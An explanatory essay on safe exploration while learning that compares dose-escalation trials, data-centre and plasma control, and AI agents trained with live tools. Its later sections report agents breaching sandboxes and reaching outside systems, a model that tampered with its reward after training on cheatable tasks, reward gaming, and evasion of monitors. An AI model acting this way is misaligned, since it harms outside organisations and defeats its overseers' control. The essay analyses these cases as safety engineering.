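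The traditional plan, called the 3+3 design, gives a dose to three patients and waits, typically for three or four weeks.

- If none has a severe reaction, the next three patients get the next higher dose.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them reacts severely.
- If two or more of the three or six patients react severely, the trial stops and recommends the dose below.

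Let $p$ be the chance of a severe reaction at some dose. The probability that the trial moves past it is

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \times (1-p)^3.$$

The first term is the probability that none of the first three patients has a severe reaction. The second is the probability that one of them does but none of the next three do. At a dose where 25 per cent of patients react severely, these probabilities are 42 and 18 per cent, so the trial moves to a higher dose 60 per cent of the time.

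Suppose a trial has five doses, and doctors would ideally choose dose 3, with a 25 per cent chance of a severe reaction:

| Dose | Chance of a severe reaction | Trial reaches this dose | Trial recommends this dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 97% | 35% |
| 3 | 25% | 88% | 41% |
| 4 | 45% | 53% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 12% | 1% |

In the remaining 3 per cent of trials, even dose 1 appears too toxic. The trial treats 13.5 patients on average, of whom 2.8 have a severe reaction. It finds the right dose less than half the time, and about seven patients get dose 1 or 2, which may be too weak to help them. An ineffective dose also harms someone with advanced cancer, but a cost signal based only on side effects would not include that harm.

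Starting at dose 2 would reduce the average number of patients treated to 10.4, of whom 2.7 would have severe reactions, almost the same number as in the original trial. If each dose were as toxic as the next one up in the table, starting at dose 2 would mean treating 7.4 patients on average, with 2.6 severe reactions. The number of severe reactions hardly changes because they end the trial. In effect, the 3+3 design fixes that number in advance, and the speed of escalation determines how many patients get weak doses. But the share of patients who have severe reactions rises from 20 per cent in the original trial to 35 per cent when the more toxic drug is started at dose 2, and fatal reactions are counted the same as other severe ones.

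The 3+3 design is wasteful because it forgets what happened at lower doses. In 1990, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method, which fits one curve to the results at all doses and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. In a simplified version, doctors consider three equally likely possibilities:

| Possibility | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
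|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| As expected | 5% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| Harsh drug | 10% | 25% | 45% | 60% | 75% |

If three patients take dose 2 without a severe reaction, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the drug is mild from 33 to 43 per cent and lowers the probability that it is harsh to 21 per cent. The estimated toxicity is then 23 per cent at dose 3 and 40 per cent at dose 4, so the next patient gets dose 3.

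The method depends on the possibilities that doctors enter. If two of the three patients had reacted severely at dose 2, the estimated risk at that dose would still be only 22 per cent, because none of the possibilities puts it above 25 per cent. The trial would continue at a dose that had just harmed two of three patients. Trials that use this method therefore add simple stopping rules that override the model. The rover that assumed gentle slopes had the same weakness, but doctors watching a trial can see that the model is wrong.

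In a drug trial, the wait between patients matters as much as the dose. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms appeared after roughly an hour, when all six had already received the drug. All six developed organ failure, though they survived. If the doctors had waited a day after dosing the first man, the other five would probably have escaped harm. The robot fleet that updated its policy only once a day had the same problem.

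Some modern cancer drugs work just as well below the highest tolerable dose, so finding a tolerable dose quickly isn't always the right goal. In 2024 the FDA asked companies to compare several doses before approval instead of settling on the highest tolerable one. Comparing doses takes more patients and more time, but it leads to a better final dosing policy. Patients in these trials have consented, and doctors can stop early, but later patients get most of the benefit.

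### Industrial control

Cooling systems give an agent more freedom because the harm develops slowly and operators can reverse most of it. Lazic and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, let an agent learn to control fans and water valves on a working server floor at Google. For the first few hours, it varied the controls at random in small steps, within a range operators considered safe. It learned enough from this to regulate temperature and airflow more efficiently than the existing controllers.

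Google then gave an AI system direct control of cooling at several data centres. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, which Google's research company DeepMind published in 2018, the system chose new settings every five minutes. It discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence, and the local control system checked the rest against the operators' limits. Operators deliberately kept the permitted range of settings narrow and could take over at any time. Even with these restrictions, energy savings rose from 12 per cent at the start to around 30 per cent after some months.

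More recently, researchers have trained controllers without deliberate exploration. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on past operating data and ran it in a commercial data centre for 2,000 hours. It used 14 to 21 per cent less energy for cooling and violated no safety limits. If the hours are independent, the rule of three rules out a rate above about one violation a month with 95 per cent confidence. That is decent evidence of safety when a fault would only waste some electricity or overheat a few servers, but very weak evidence when it could burn down the building.

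A fallback controller bounds the harm only if it takes over early enough. Suppose a server room must stay below 27 degrees and can warm by at most 0.3 degrees a minute, and the control system checks it every five minutes. If the fallback needs another three minutes to take effect, the room can warm by $0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$ degrees before the warming stops. The agent may therefore experiment only while the room is below 24.6 degrees. Checking every minute would raise this limit to 25.8, so faster monitoring lets the agent explore over a wider range of temperatures at the same level of safety.

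A fallback can also change which learner is best. Suppose a fallback limits the cost of every episode to 2 without slowing the learning of the four invented learners. D's excess cost then falls from 5,900 to 100, A's from 1,800 to 200 and B's from 6,000 to 2,000. D now has the lowest excess cost of these three because it learns quickly and the fallback limits its high early costs.

Human intervention works only for slow systems. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues used a learned policy to control fusion plasma, an extremely hot gas held in place by magnetic fields. The policy commanded 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, far too fast for a person to step in. They trained it entirely in a simulator and then ran it unchanged on a Swiss research reactor. A small reactor can survive an occasional loss of plasma control,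 but the same failure could damage a much larger one. A policy for a large reactor could therefore do little of its training on the reactor itself.

Industrial systems also change with the weather and new equipment. A model based on a few hours of data from March is of little use in an August heatwave, so the agent has to learn again. But the owner usually pays for the mistakes, so weighing them against savings is more reasonable than in driving. The power grid is an exception because a blackout affects everyone connected to it.

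### AI agents trained with live tools

In this sector, an agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to run code, edit files or send requests over a network. AI companies train such agents by giving them tasks and rewarding successful attempts. The agent normally works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A sandbox serves the same purpose as a driving simulator, but it actually executes the agent's commands, which can affect other people's computers if the isolation fails.

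That happened several times in 2026. Some of the cases occurred in evaluations, where the agent acts but does not learn from the result. These include the unauthorised access in July to systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that this happened during a training run, which makes it the clearest case of exploration reaching a real system.

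OpenAI responded by stopping some of the exploration. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Besides the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quoted chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the company had always intended to act if capabilities outstripped "the pace of safety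 and alignment".

The September incident led to another pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its containment, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company had by then informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

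The AI company Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. The company had already slowed its training in April, for a different reason, by stopping all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found faults in over 10 per cent of them, such as broken tasks or tasks the model could pass by cheating.

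These faults matter because the agent learns from them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model then tended to attack systems outside its task and to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not behave as badly. This suggests that poor exploration can make the final policy worse as well as cause harm during training, whereas the warehouse robot's early near misses ended once it had learned to avoid them. All 80 environments were faulty, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few faulty ones among many good ones would do.

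### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to document their safety precautions before continuing any reinforcement-learning run that trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moves the argument from deployment to the earlier stage of training, when the agent is still exploring and nobody knows what policy it will learn.

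OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover training good behaviour, containing the agent and monitoring its actions. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the proposed review. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company.

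A safety case of this kind has to rest mainly on the barriers around the agent, because the policy changes throughout the run and so a count of clean trials cannot support it. Suppose containment fails in one run out of 1,000 and monitoring misses one in 100 of those failures. If containment and monitoring fail independently, an unnoticed escape happens about once in 100,000 runs. But an agent that can get past containment may also be better than average at evading monitoring, in which case the rate could be much closer to one in 1,000.

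In October, METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. In its own tests, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. The company also acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

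Some of the proposal has since become practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

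These pauses hurt companies that are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, but they are short compared with the tests in other sectors. The 600 days that one warehouse robot needs to demonstrate a low injury rate would be impractical for an AI agent, because the company would replace the agent long before the test finished. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evidence about one model may therefore be out of date before anyone can finish collecting it.

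### Where the comparison with physical control fails

Safe exploration methods need a cost signal, and there is no agreed one for AI agents. A thermometer shows when a room is too hot, and a collision is usually obvious, but whether a network request is harmful depends on whose computer receives it and what they have permitted. US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that one incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. That incident happened in an evaluation, but a training algorithm would also have recorded zero cost for it because it went undetected, and might have rewarded the agent for completing its task.

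People can misjudge a monitor's warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer.

Penalizing an agent whenever the monitor catches it can teach it either to behave or to avoid getting caught. When Anthropic added a classifier to its training environments, it had to adapt the classifier to avoid encouraging evasion. In an earlier training run, a model had piled on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the company reverted to a version of the model from three days earlier. An agent that controls cooling doesn't pose this problem if its penalty depends on a thermometer it can't tamper with.

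AI agents also have no known safe set to start from. Switching the agent off is safe, but it doesn't help to certify anything else. The rover could certify a neighbouring cell because slopes change gradually, whereas one wrong character in a command can delete a customer's records instead of a temporary file. Testing a finished model doesn't reliably identify a safe policy either. After its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

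For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a safe set is a sandbox, but its safety depends on how capable the model inside it is. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, whereas a warehouse wall does not weaken as a robot learns to drive. This is why OpenAI keeps testing its containment with its strongest models. CoLSafe-MDP and ActSafe rely on the assumption that correct certificates stay correct, which therefore fails here even if nobody changes the sandbox.

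Companies can still control how long a violation lasts. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, compared with more than 700,000 over three months. This monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. An hour may still be too long for an irreversible action such as publishing private data, so blocking the action before it runs is safer where possible.

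The outside organisations that bear this harm usually have not agreed to the experiment and may not know about it, so they are more like pedestrians near a self-driving car than patients in a trial.

| Sector | Practice away from the real system | Worst single error | Pace of change | Who bears the harm | Measure that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Extensive, in simulators and from recordings | Death, irreversible | Gradual, with sudden gaps such as school buses | Passengers and other road users | Injury and death rate of each software release |
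| Medicine | Limited, mostly from records | Death, irreversible | Slow for the body, faster for medical practice | Patients | Total harm to patients before doctors find a good treatment, including harm from doses that are too weak |
| Industrial control | Good, from simulators and operating data | Usually reversible in slow systems | Seasonal, and whenever equipment changes | Mostly the owner, but the public in a blackout | Excess cost during learning with the fallback in place |
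| AI agents | In sandboxes, which may fail | Wide-ranging and sometimes irreversible | Very fast, including the agent itself | Outside people and organisations | Worst unauthorised action, and the time until someone stops it |
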